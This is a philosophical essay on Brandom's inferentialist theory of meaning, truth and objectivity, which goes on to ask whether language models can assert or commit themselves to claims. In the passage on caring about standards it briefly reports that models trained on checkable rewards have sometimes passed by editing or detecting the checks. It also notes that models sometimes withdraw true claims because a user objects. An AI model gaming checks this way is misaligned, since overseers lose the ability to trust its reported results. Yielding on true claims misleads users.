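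Brandom argues that a game without these features would not contain assertions. He imagines someone who says, "I just believe that cows look goofy, that's all", and insists that nothing follows from it. We can make sense of one isolated belief, but if all of a person's beliefs were isolated, we could infer nothing else about him from what he was prepared to say, and we would have no reason to call the sentences his beliefs. The game also needs entitlement, because asking for reasons would be pointless if nobody could ever lack them.

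Inferentialism is the view that a claim's content consists in its role in reasoning: what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Suppose a harbour town has a bridge whose roadway lifts to let ships through. A ship's pilot who says "The bridge is open" may mean that the roadway is up, while a driver who says it may mean that cars can cross. Only the pilot's claim rules out "Cars are crossing the bridge". His claim also supports steering towards the gap, while the driver's supports driving across. For an inferentialist, the difference in what the two speakers mean consists in these differences in what their claims rule out and support.

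Incompatibility can also be used to define entailment. One claim entails another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red", because whatever rules out its being red rules out its being vermilion. "The bridge is open to lorries" entails "The bridge is open", but not the reverse, because a three-tonne weight limit would rule out only the claim about lorries. Brandom distinguishes entailment from two weaker relations, inferences that pass on commitment, as deductive arguments do, and inferences that pass on only entitlement, as inductive arguments do. For example, the absence of a closure notice on the road authority's website may entitle someone to say that the bridge is open without committing them to that claim.

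Brandom holds that the reasoning that fixes content includes both steps from one sentence to another and the circumstances in which it is right to apply a word, such as seeing a raised barrier. He calls this view strong inferentialism. Hyperinferentialism counts only relations between sentences, and he thinks it is plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts.

### Two speakers keep score

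In Brandom's theory, each person in a conversation keeps a score, which is a record of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. They update it when someone speaks. Brandom (2015) says in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* that to understand an assertion is to know how it changes this score. The content of a sentence is then roughly a rule that gives, for any score, the new score after someone asserts the sentence.

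Suppose the neighbour is talking to the engineer who supervised the bridge's closure this morning. They agree about everything relevant except whether the bridge is open. The neighbour says that it is, and each of them updates the score.

| Entry | The neighbour's record | The engineer's record |
|---|---|---|
| He is committed to "The bridge is open" | Yes | Yes |
| He is committed to "Cars may cross it" | Yes | Yes |
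| He has good reasons for what he said | Yes, he crossed it last night | Yes, given what he knew |
| The bridge is open | Yes | No |
| Others may rely on his claim in their own reasoning | Yes | No |

The engineer's record shows that someone can have good reasons for a false claim. She doesn't blame the neighbour, but she won't plan her route by what he told her.

The engineer also takes the neighbour to be committed to things he would deny. Brandom's example is a person who knows that all the yachts in a harbour are sloops. If someone else says that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour, this person will take the speaker to be committed to its being a sloop, whether or not the speaker knows it. Likewise, the engineer knows that the bridge has a cracked girder, so she takes the neighbour to be committed to the claim that a bridge with a cracked girder is open to traffic.

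The engineer can report his belief in two ways. "He believes that the bridge is open" describes it in terms he would accept. In "He believes of a bridge with a cracked girder that it is open", the words after "of" are her own description, and she is responsible for their accuracy. He may not know about the crack. The words after "that" give what he believes about the bridge. Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, compares them to two sets of books. A scorekeeper records in one what a speaker takes himself to be committed to, and in the other what he is actually committed to, given the facts as she understands them.

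With a *de re* report, the engineer can state both her own view and the neighbour's in one sentence: "He believes of this bridge, which we closed at dawn, that it is open." The sentence also shows that they disagree about the same bridge. If he had been talking about the footbridge upstream, she would have had nothing to correct.

Until he learns about the closure, the neighbour can do the same to her by saying, "She believes of this bridge, which is open, that it is closed." His report has the same form as hers, so the form can't show which of them is right. They walk to the river to find out, and he sees the lowered barrier and a closure notice. He now has a commitment that he didn't infer and that, by his own standards, is incompatible with his earlier claim. Throughout Brandom's account, perception and action keep leading people to commitments that conflict with ones they already have.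 The neighbour may later say, "I believed of a closed bridge that it was open", applying to himself the distinction that the engineer applied to him.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), where he developed the theory, Brandom concluded that all these perspectives share a structure, in which every scorekeeper distinguishes what is correct from what somebody merely takes to be correct. Scorekeepers may disagree about which claims are correct, and no one's perspective, including that of the community as a whole, settles the question for everyone else. Brandom thinks it is a mistake to explain correctness by contrasting an individual with "us", because the group's opinion then becomes the standard. On his account, the basic social relation is between two people who keep score on each other, either of whom may be wrong.

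### What a claim rules out

Someone might still suspect that "The bridge is open" is only a shorter way of saying "I can now properly assert that the bridge is open." Whenever the neighbour can properly assert the first sentence, he seems able to properly assert the second, which describes what he is doing when he asserts the first. If a sentence's meaning were just the conditions for asserting it, the two sentences would mean the same thing, and the claim about the bridge would be a claim about the speaker's standing in a conversation.

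Brandom replies that the two sentences rule out different things. His example is "The swatch is red", but the point also applies to the bridge.

| Further claim | Rules out "The bridge is open"? | Rules out "I can now properly assert that the bridge is open"? |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not exist" | No | Yes |
| "I have no information about the bridge" | No | Yes |
| "Engineers closed the bridge at dawn, but all my evidence suggests that it is open" | Yes | No |

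Nobody could sensibly say "I do not exist", but the bridge might have been open even if the neighbour had never been born. Brandom also uses the sentence "Rational beings never evolved". It isn't ideal for his example of a swatch, or for a bridge, because somebody has to make them. But it works well for "The river is in flood", because rivers flooded long before anyone could say so.

The result is the same if we replace "can properly assert" with Brandom's more precise terms, "is committed to" and "is entitled to". The neighbour only has to remember what he just said to find out whether he is committed to the claim that the bridge is open, but he has to look at the bridge, or ask someone who has, to find out whether it is open. "If I am entitled to claim that the bridge is open, then it is open" is a bad principle for anyone whose evidence can mislead him, whereas "If the bridge is open,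 then it is open" can't fail.

Brandom gives another pair of sentences, "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". We could use "foresee" so that he may assert either sentence whenever he may assert the other. Even so, "I will die in the next ten minutes" rules out the first but not the second.

Replacing "I" with "everyone" makes no difference. "Engineers closed the bridge before anyone woke up, and nobody has heard" is compatible with "Everyone in town has good reason to accept that the bridge is open," but not with "The bridge is open." Brandom concludes that ordinary claims about the world are not claims about who accepts or may assert anything. He thinks this holds even if people's attitudes produce commitments and entitlements, as long as people treat the right claims as incompatible.

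### Whether the community becomes infallible again

The last part of Brandom's conclusion is the hardest to defend. He holds that nobody was committed or entitled to anything until people began to treat each other as committed and entitled. If people's attitudes create commitments and entitlements, perhaps a community can't be wrong about them, and would therefore be infallible in the way described in the previous section.

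Suppose everyone in a town has always treated "The girder has a hairline crack" as compatible with "The bridge is safe". If the town's attitudes determine which claims are incompatible, then these two claims are compatible. The townspeople could be wrong about whether the girder is cracked, but not about whether the bridge can be safe with such a crack.

Brandom answers that people's attitudes create commitments without settling everything those commitments involve. If a farmer and a miller sign a contract to trade a whole harvest at a fixed price per tonne, their signatures create the debt, but the amount depends on the weight of the grain, which neither knows. Similarly, when the townspeople call the bridge safe, they commit themselves to whatever actually follows from its being safe. If engineers later discover that hairline cracks spread under heavy traffic, they will have learned something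 about what the town's claim already ruled out. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Brandom treats discovering what follows from what and discovering the facts as two aspects of one process.

But nobody in this town has recorded that the crack matters. If a commitment always exists according to some scorekeeper, and every scorekeeper leaves this one out, it is unclear why the townspeople have it. If they do have it, their attitudes don't seem to be its source. Brandom can reply that we are scorekeepers too, and that we can see the town is wrong. This reply works for the imaginary town, but not for an error that everyone on Earth makes and nobody ever discovers, because then no one is in a position to record it.

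Even in that case, people can sensibly say "We may all be wrong about this", and the argument about incompatibility explains why. Members of Brandom's community therefore cannot treat their agreement as proof that they are right. But Brandom hasn't fully explained in social terms what makes them wrong when no one will ever notice. To explain that, he has to say that their commitments reach as far as the facts do, and this explanation relies on the facts.

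Kripke's sceptic would raise the related point that the town has treated "open" and "closed" as incompatible only a finite number of times, and those occasions fit many different rules. Brandom replies that using a word correctly or incorrectly is something people actually do, and that the puzzle arises when philosophers contrast how people use words with how they ought to use them. The practice he starts from therefore already contains a difference between correct and incorrect moves, and he doesn't try to describe it in terms that leave out right and wrong. This would be circular if he were trying to reduce norms to behaviour, but he is trying to explain how norms about commitment and entitlement can produce claims that answer to their subject matter.

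### Hale and Wright on whether incompatibility can do the work

Hale and Wright, in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, doubt that Brandom can do even this. Crispin Wright had himself described a community with no standard above it in 1980. They separate two questions that they suspect Brandom of conflating. The Truth question is how a claim can be false when the speaker is entitled to make it. The Objectivity question is how a claim can be about something other than the speaker's own situation. Brandom mostly discusses the Objectivity question.

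Hale and Wright's first difficulty concerns the definition of incompatibility. A stubborn driver might be committed to "The bridge is open" while looking at a lowered barrier. Her evidence still entitles her to say that the bridge is closed, so commitment to one claim doesn't seem to prevent entitlement to the other. They suggest that "preclude" must mean something more like "make illegal", so that the rules of the game cancel her entitlement.

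They then argue that the definition still gives the wrong results. Their argument works with these three sentences:

1. "The bridge is open."
2. "I can now properly assert that the bridge is open."
3. "No one knows anything about whether the bridge is open."

Sentence (3) is incompatible with (2) but not with (1). On Brandom's definition, this means that commitment to (3) cancels entitlement to (2) but not entitlement to (1). But the problem arose because anyone entitled to (1) seems to be entitled to (2), and vice versa. If so, whatever cancels entitlement to (2) also cancels entitlement to (1), and the definition makes (3) incompatible with both. Brandom could deny that the entitlements always go together, but then the old notion of assertibility would already distinguish (1) from (2), and he wouldn't need the new one.

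Adding a requirement of rationality to the definition doesn't solve the problem. Hale and Wright compare "All ravens are black" with "We have evidence that all ravens are black and no significant evidence against it." A grey raven in the Cairngorms would make the first sentence false but not necessarily the second, since the raven might go unseen. Yet a rational person who accepts the second sentence can't also accept an entitlement to say that there is a grey raven there, because that entitlement would be evidence against the generalisation. To distinguish the two sentences, we have to say that the first conflicts with there being a grey raven and the second with our having evidence of one. Hale and Wright point out that this explanation depends on what the sentences mean, which is what Brandom was trying to explain.

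Brandom anticipated part of this. In a note crediting Wright, he accepts that two claims which rule out different things can share only their *prima facie* entitlements, the ones a speaker has before anyone checks them against his other commitments. Scorekeepers then remove the entitlements that conflict with those commitments. On this view, someone who accepts (3) loses his entitlement to (2) at the second stage but may keep his entitlement to (1). This avoids the contradiction, but only because the scorekeepers already treat (3) as ruling out (2) but not (1). So incompatibility has to be part of the practice from the start, and keeping separate records of commitment and entitlement doesn't explain it. Brandom can still describe a practice whose claims are objective, but his explanation of how it comes to have such claims is weaker than he suggests.

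Hale and Wright prefer to begin with truth, using a property that Wright calls superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if some accessible body of information supports it and that support would survive any amount of further checking and any improvement in the information. The neighbour's claim that the bridge is open fails this test because a visit to the bridge would overturn it. But the claim "The neighbour can properly assert that the bridge is open" may pass, since his evidence last night was good.

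In unpublished notes that they quote, Brandom says he suspects this proposal of circularity. If "improved" information may include new false beliefs, any justified claim might lose its support. If it may not, the definition of improvement seems to rely on truth. Hale and Wright answer that each new belief would at least have to be justified, and that as people's justified beliefs increase it should become harder to add false ones. They also offer a definition that avoids the word "true". A body of information J improves on another, I, if three conditions hold:

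- for some *p*, J includes *p*, I does not, and *p*
- for no *p* does J include *p* and I not include it, when not-*p*
- for every *p*, if I includes *p*, and *p*, then J includes *p*

J adds some knowledge, adds no errors, and loses no knowledge. They then widen the first condition so that dropping an error also counts as an improvement.

The definition avoids the word "true", but the bare "and *p*" in the first condition holds only if things are as *p* describes them. If *p* is "The bridge is open", the bridge must be open for the condition to hold. Hale and Wright don't think this is a fault, because they want to show that truth and justification are different standards and don't claim to analyse truth. Still, the definition presupposes claims that answer to the world. Superassertibility also has the same trouble as Misak's view with lost facts, such as the uncounted crossings in 1931,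 because no accessible information supports any particular number.

### Habermas and the authority of facts

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas admired Brandom's project, but in an essay published in 2000 he doubted that it achieved enough objectivity. Brandom holds that the world consists of facts that already have a conceptual structure. Habermas called this view conceptual realism and worried that it turned knowledge into something people passively receive.

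Brandom replies that people have to act to find out how things already are. An engineer who wants to know whether a girder is sound predicts how it will bend under a load and then tests the prediction. He also calls facts conceptual, meaning that a fact is something a true claim would state, and that it can follow from other facts or rule them out. Before there were any speakers, it was a fact that nobody used concepts, although nobody could state it then. We have to understand what it is to make a claim to understand what a fact is, but it doesn't follow that facts began when people started making claims. Brandom compares this to a physicist who can explain a new kind of particle only by describing the detector she has built for it. When she switches the detector on, she may find that the particles have been there all along.

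Brandom thinks Habermas reads his explanation in the wrong order. Brandom says he uses social practice to explain what it is for people to give facts authority over the correctness of what they say, and that talk of a structured world adds nothing to this explanation. If he had instead failed to get objectivity out of social practice and then brought in a ready-made world of facts to supply it, those facts would have had an authority over people that no one had given them.

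Two friends who settle a bet by tossing a coin give the coin authority over who wins, but they don't decide how it lands. Brandom, once Rorty's student, thinks this distinction between granting authority and deciding the outcome answers Rorty's worry that responsibility to the facts is a leftover from authoritarian politics and culture. He calls Rorty's response an overreaction. People can give a bridge authority over whether their claims about it are correct without thinking that it issues commands.

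The comparison is imperfect. The friends can call off the bet and remain friends, but if McDowell is right, people who withdrew all authority from the facts would no longer be making claims.

Habermas also worried that Brandom had blurred the difference between facts we discover and norms we make. His example is the rule that bank employees ought to wear neckties, whose justification depends on what people in a certain culture associate with trustworthiness. Brandom accepts the difference. In his terms, it may be a fact that bank clerks are committed to wearing neckties, but that fact depends on what people have done and accepted, while the crack in the girder does not. His theory therefore allows some claims to answer to speakers' attitudes and others to things independent of them, as the spelling of "colour" and the state of the bridge seemed to require.

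Because Brandom replies to Habermas that conceptual realism is not supposed to explain objectivity, he can't use it to fill gaps in his account of scorekeeping. If Hale and Wright are correct that commitment and entitlement alone don't yield the right incompatibilities, he can't appeal to the structure of the world to supply them.

### A consensus theory for language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories on which sentences represent the world. A model can go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without a programmed rule of logic, because it has learned from many examples how people use the words. Sellars and Brandom call such inferences material because what makes them good is what the sentences are about, not their logical form. Arai and Tsugawa admit that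 the match is incomplete, since Brandom's theory is about whole propositions, while a model computes with long lists of numbers. They also leave open whether models really use concepts.

Arai and Tsugawa go further when they discuss truth. They say that a model that handles only text is connected to the world through its training text, human feedback and its conversations with users, all of which people can alter. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably repeat the error. They conclude that a consensus theory of truth, on which a community of language users determines what is true, fits conversational models best. On their account, human raters' preferences make a model's outputs correct or incorrect, and a low rating works as a sanction. They add that models can also rate one another without people. They count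 Brandom's theory of truth as a consensus theory.

When Brandom says that we can understand the correctness of claims "entirely in social, inferential terms", he is describing how people come to treat claims as answerable to the facts. His wording gives some grounds for thinking that people settle the facts by agreeing, but his account doesn't imply it.

Brandom's argument about incompatibility counts against the consensus theory. "Engineers have closed the bridge, and no rater has heard about it" rules out "The bridge is open" but not "Raters prefer the answer that the bridge is open", so the two claims have different contents. Brandom also holds that "It is true that the bridge is open" rules out exactly what "The bridge is open" rules out, including a closure that nobody has noticed. A consensus theory would make the sentence about truth compatible with such a closure. Arai and Tsugawa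 themselves describe Brandom's view that calling a claim true is a way of endorsing it, but someone who endorses a claim about a bridge is not reporting that other people agree.

On Brandom's account, raters don't settle whether an answer is true either. A rater who marks down an answer is one scorekeeper among others, and the engineer may think the rating was a mistake. A score built from many ratings may usefully summarize what the raters prefer, but treating it as the standard of truth would give their collective opinion the privileged position that Brandom denies to every community.

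The apple example shows that people can make a model unreliable by changing its training text. A child who learned about apples only from doctored picture books would make the same mistake, and anyone with an apple could correct her. Her claim would be false because of the colour of apples, even though she learned it from the books.

Arai and Tsugawa recognise that Brandom's conceptual realism is hard to reconcile with their view, and on that point they side with Habermas. They add that a model trained only on text may fit hyperinferentialism but not the strong inferentialism that Brandom defends. They don't consider this a problem, because their discussion can extend to models that take in images. But a model that receives a picture of the lowered barrier is connected to the bridge through more than what people write, so they lose part of their case for a consensus theory.

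Brandom's account allows a listener to assess a model's output without appealing to consensus. If a driver treats a model's statement "The bridge is open" as a claim, she can ask what follows from it and what it rules out. When she reaches the bridge and finds the barrier lowered, she can record that the claim was false before deciding whether to attribute the mistake to the model, the company that runs it, or herself for relying on it.

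## Whether a model can commit itself to what it says

The driver at the lowered barrier can blame the model for her wasted trip only if "The bridge is open" was the model's own assertion. Someone who asserts something vouches for it, so others may rely on it and complain to the speaker if it is false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal faced a dispute over who had vouched for a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its answer was that he could apply for the reduction after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the suggestion and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt damages.

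This settled who had to pay, but that isn't always whoever acted. If a bakery's van driver hits a parked car, the bakery may have to pay for the damage even though the driver caused it.

### Whose assertion it might be

Perhaps the company asserts things through the model, as the bus company does through its timetable. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article that rejects the idea. A proxy has to speak for a particular person or organization, but in ordinary use of a chatbot nobody clearly vouches for the content. No one at the company looked at the sentence about the bridge, and perhaps no one there ever will.

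Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks proxy accounts fail. When one person tells another something, the speaker takes on a responsibility to that hearer in particular, so Löhr calls the gap that a chatbot leaves "interpersonal and directed". The best candidate to fill it seems to be the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak at all, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

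The Moffatt case suggests that both writers are too quick to rule out the company as the one committed to what a chatbot says. No one at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's sentence either, but the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and the tribunal held it to the answers. A company can authorise something to speak for it without checking every sentence. This reasoning applies less well to a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker has no policy about bridges and usually warns users that the answers may be wrong.

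Some philosophers call a model's outputs proto-assertions, and compare the model to a small child who has half learned what a claim is. Sambrotta objects that the model hasn't half learned the norms of inference, because it responds to a different kind of norm, which governs which tokens occur together. Others say that users play a game of make-believe in which the output counts as somebody's statement. Sambrotta finds this more helpful, and classes the outputs as "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no one takes on the commitments. They are like a wedding performed by a passer-by who has no power to marry anyone. But the driver wasn't playing a game when she set out for the bridge, or at least didn't know that she was.

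### What a model does when someone challenges it

The police expect the witness who lives beside the bridge to give reasons for her claim, to withdraw it when she learns of the closure, and not to repeat it to the next officer who calls. If she keeps misleading them, she may lose their trust or get into trouble. These four conditions for being committed to what one says recur in the literature.

How far a model meets them depends on what information reaches it. During a conversation, the network's input includes the text so far, so a correction can affect later answers, but the weights normally stay the same. When the driver starts a new conversation, the correction is no longer in the input, unless the product has a memory feature that saves notes and adds them to later inputs. Developers may also retrain the model, which changes the weights and therefore the answers everyone receives.

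| Condition | Within a conversation | In a new conversation without memory | With saved notes or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons on challenge | The model can produce reasons, often relevant ones | It can still produce reasons, but has no record of its earlier claim | Notes can restore the record; retraining can change the reasons it produces |
| Withdrawing when refuted | It often does, though it may also withdraw a true claim because the user objects | It has no earlier claim before it to withdraw | Notes can bring the claim back for correction; retraining can make the error less likely |
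| Keeping the withdrawal | It can while the correction is in its input, but may slip back | The old answer may return | Notes may preserve the correction for one user, retraining for all users, but neither is certain to work |
| Bearing consequences | The user may stop relying on it | Nothing carries over to it | Developers may alter or retire it, but philosophers dispute whether that is bad for it |

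The table also shows why it is hard to say what the speaker is. The same weights may produce "The bridge is open" for one user and "The bridge is closed" for another at the same time. If the speaker is the set of weights, it often contradicts itself. If the speaker is whatever takes part in a single conversation, it can be fairly consistent, but nobody can ask it to answer for its claims the next day. An assistant that keeps notes on its dealings with one user is closer to a person with a poor memory who relies on a diary.

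### Two challenges to one answer

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested the giving and withdrawing of reasons in a single conversation. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic, for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the answer as Brandom reads a passage of Hegel, as a set of commitments whose consequences a reader can work out. He found four:

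- adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies
- AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated people
- they carry real risks, including dependency and loss of privacy
- a ban would therefore be disproportionate, and governments should regulate them instead

Muhammad first challenged Claude by asking for the answer again in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Brandom had argued that vocabulary brings inferences with it. Someone who uses "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, accepts an inference from being German to being cruel. In the same way, a person who agrees that a product exploits lonely people seems to have accepted a reason for banning it. In its second answer, Claude used the new terms and called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating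 apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that this comparison doesn't explain why regulation is enough when a company deliberately exploits loneliness. Claude also didn't reconsider how free the users' choices are if the product is designed to manipulate them.

Muhammad then asked Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with what it had said about comfort. Claude accepted that there was "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms proved severe and widespread. But it never stated that the claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude could describe what a revision would involve without quite making one. He calls its explanations tools within our space of reasons, but not yet clear moves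 by a participant.

The test was one conversation with one model on one topic, and Muhammad describes it as narrow. He didn't repeat the prompts to see whether the answers varied, or give them to people for comparison. The second challenge was also flawed because he asked about imaginary studies, so "if the data showed severe harm" was an appropriate way to answer. A careful person who had seen no such studies would have no reason to say her earlier claim was false. A better test would be to give the model a real refutation, such as the road authority's closure notice, and see whether it withdrew the claim and what it then inferred.

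Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged as Claude did. He replies that a person who hedges belongs to a practice in which others can remind her of what she said and make her revise it, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. This may be true, but he didn't learn it from the three answers. If Claude had plainly withdrawn its claim, he could still have said that nothing bound it to the withdrawal.

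### Following a norm and taking part in one

Sambrotta argues that such a test could never settle the matter, because behaving like someone who follows a rule is different from following it. Some hold that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way, a view Brandom calls regularism. The small network that gave 115 for 68 + 57 shows the problem with this view, since its regularities fit more than one rule. An adult who corrects a child, according to Sambrotta, treats the child as having undertaken a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas developers who adjust a model's weights only change how likely it is to produce certain words.

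Looking inside the model wouldn't settle the matter either. Sambrotta (2023) takes the title of *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* from Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of. He was responding to the journal *Nature* and two associations of editors, which had ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author because it "cannot take responsibility" for its work. On his reading, they still allowed that it could contribute to science, and he thinks the two views are inconsistent. He argues that only something that can be responsible for its words is a competent user of language, and that it can be responsible only if we can teach it by sanctioning its mistakes. Today's machines, in his view, fail this condition because they cannot appreciate punishment or reward.

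Two requirements are mixed together here. One is that the system should do better after people respond to its failures, which training on human feedback can achieve. The other is that the response should matter to the system, as a reprimand matters to a child, and nothing in the mathematics of training shows that it does. But if rule-following doesn't depend on inner states, as Sambrotta says, it is puzzling that being unable to suffer should rule it out.

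*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) draws a similar distinction in a way that is easier to test. A program that captions pictures conforms to a norm if it outputs "There is a tiger" whenever the picture shows a tiger. A person who says the same words takes part in the norm, because she can offer it as a reason and other people can challenge her. They may deny that the norm applied, if she saw only a large tabby cat. They may also reject the norm itself by asking "Says who?" The United States Supreme Court settled such a dispute in 1893, when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables rather than fruit for the purposes of an import tax.

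Challenges of this kind are common. Schlangen cites a study that found that about half of infants' early attempts to communicate led to some repair of a misunderstanding. Another study, of conversations in several languages, found that speakers attempted a repair about every 1.4 minutes. Schlangen rejects the objection that a program which was always accurate would not need repair, because the objection assumes a single correct set of norms for the program to match, and a word like "weed" has no such set.

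Schlangen, writing about GPT-3, imagines holding up two objects, asking it which one is green, and getting back its earlier sentence about green being refreshing and vibrant. Current chatbots ask users what they mean, accept corrections, and will discuss whether a dandelion is a weed. Schlangen thought that a system which could explain itself by a coherent set of norms and react to corrections would go some way towards meaningful language use, and chatbots have made progress by that standard. He also claimed that the organisation which deploys a system must take responsibility for its "commitments" because the system cannot "suffer the consequences". That claim doesn't depend on how well the system converses.

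*Asymmetric Communication* makes this independence explicit. On its account, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no behaviour can show that a system has such a position. The paper leaves open whether future institutions might give a machine one. If they might, whether a model can commit itself depends partly on us. We already hold companies to their word, although a company feels nothing. It has money to lose, records that survive changes of staff, and an address for complaints. Someone could give an AI system a permanent public record and a fund for paying damages. But a company acts through people who care about losing its money, and it isn't clear that the comparison still works for a system without such people.

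### Abilities built by algorithm and by training

Brandom discussed artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), where he asks how the ability to speak might arise from simpler abilities. Some abilities consist entirely of simpler ones. Long division, for example, is just multiplying and subtracting in the right order, so anyone who can multiply, subtract and follow the steps can divide. Brandom calls this algorithmic elaboration. Other abilities come from training. A child who can scribble with a crayon may learn to draw a face after many attempts and corrections, but drawing a face isn't a fixed sequence of scribbles. How a child learns it depends on the child, so lessons that work for one may fail with another.

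Brandom takes the classical programme of artificial intelligence to claim that some set of basic abilities meets two conditions: a system that used these abilities according to an algorithm would be able to speak a language, and something that can't speak at all could have each of them. Without the second condition, the claim would be trivial, since the basic abilities might already include speaking.

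Brandom's main doubt concerns changes of belief. When the engineers close the bridge, they also make it true that the bridge is shut on the baker's birthday, and that it has the same status as a certain museum in Lima. A speaker can describe the closure in endlessly many such ways. She has to ignore nearly all of them and still notice that the ambulance must now go round by the ford. An animal never has this problem, because it responds only to a limited range of features. Brandom therefore suspected that speakers need an ability to ignore the right things, that only language users have this ability, and that no algorithm could build it from abilities found in things without language. He did not claim to have proved this.

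Language models fall partly on each side of Brandom's contrast. They acquired their abilities through training, and no programmer wrote rules telling them to disregard the baker's birthday. But the trained network runs an algorithm made up of simple operations such as addition and multiplication, none of which requires language. If its outputs amounted to speech, the classical claim would be true, even though people had to use training to find the algorithm. Current models mostly stick to what is relevant in ordinary conversation, so the argument about relevance gives less reason for doubt than it did in 2008.

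The word "training" can also mislead. A teacher corrects a pupil who already belongs to her community and may answer back, whereas engineers adjust a model's weights by a procedure that is itself an algorithm. Brandom's contrast therefore doesn't show that a model, just because it was trained, has entered a practice as a child does.

### Caring whether the standards are met

In a 1979 essay, Haugeland wrote, "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He later developed this remark into a theory of objectivity, chiefly in "Truth and Rule-Following", in his collection *Having Thought* (1998). His theory requires more than Brandom's. In Brandom's game, other people can attribute a commitment to a speaker whether or not she cares about it, but nobody else can have Haugeland's kind of commitment for her.

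Suppose an engineer hangs a ten-tonne load from a girder and her gauge shows that the girder has bent upwards. Her understanding of girders rules this out, so she refuses to accept the reading. She checks the gauge, repeats the test and asks a colleague to try. If the girder still bends upwards, she eventually has to revise her theory of girders or give it up. Haugeland thinks that her measurements are about the girder only because she insists that her results meet her standards, and will change those standards if the results persistently don't meet them. Without that insistence, she could record any reading at all and it would never count against what she believed.

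Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who drew heavily on Haugeland, applied this idea to machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He separates reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, quote his description of judgment as "deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". For Smith, a system with judgment would recognise that its representations differ from the things they represent and defer to those things.

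We can test the difference in programming. Models trained on checkable rewards have sometimes passed by editing the checks, or by writing a program that detects the checks and does nothing else useful. Someone who cared whether the program worked would not count this as success. In other cases, models find that a check is itself mistaken, report the problem and leave the program as it was, which is closer to what the engineer does. People falsify results too, and we don't conclude from this that no engineer cares whether a girder will hold.

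If caring means a pattern of conduct, models may have some of it, and researchers can try to measure how much. If it means that the outcome matters to the system, conduct alone will not settle whether models care. Haugeland accepted this stronger demand even though it implies that animals, which don't hold themselves to standards in this way, have no thoughts that answer to objects. Anyone who believes that a dog can be wrong about where its ball went has reason to think that Haugeland described a special human achievement rather than the minimum for being right or wrong.

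### Replies on behalf of models

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that models need nothing beyond the norms of language use to escape the symbol grounding problem, the psychologist Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could mean anything if each is connected only to other symbols. Gubelmann traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking consists of operations on inner symbols, and argues that it arises for ordinary language only if we assume a questionable theory of meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises his positive case as the claim that the meaning of words rests on a community's practices, which leave traces in the training data that a model can in principle learn from.

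This is a good reply to someone who thinks words must be separately attached to things before they can mean anything, but it shows less about commitment. A model could learn how people use words from the traces they leave in text without ever having had an obligation to anyone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* takes a model to be something that people use within their own practices, and Gubelmann's traces don't show that it is more than that.

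In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. Most objections to this take a form they call a Game of Lacks: a model can't have some feature because it lacks something that feature requires. One of their examples comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a system can assert only if others can sanction it. A sanction must be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing is bad for a language model, because it has no interests. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) makes another argument of this form: models can't grasp causal relations, so they have no theory of other minds and therefore perform no speech acts.

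One can resist such an argument in two ways. The first is to deny that the missing thing is necessary, preferably by finding people who make assertions without it. A dying man whom nobody could now punish can still tell his family where the will is, so being open to punishment can't be necessary for every assertion. A man with severe amnesia can assert that it is raining, although he won't remember it in ten minutes, so a lasting record of withdrawn claims can't be necessary for every assertion either. The second is to accept that the thing is necessary and argue that the model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form.

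Cappelen and Dever like to combine the second reply with a reversal of the argument. Suppose detectives have strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone who is only guessing objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. The detectives should conclude that he does own one. Likewise, if we can observe that Claude answers questions, and answering requires understanding, we should conclude that Claude understands.

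The comparison works only if the evidence is independent of the point in dispute. Smith's signed confession is evidence that he did it, whatever anyone thinks about guns. But "Claude answers questions" may mean only that Claude produces suitable replies, which everyone grants, or that it vouches for them, which the critics deny. The argument depends on the second meaning, which the observation doesn't support.

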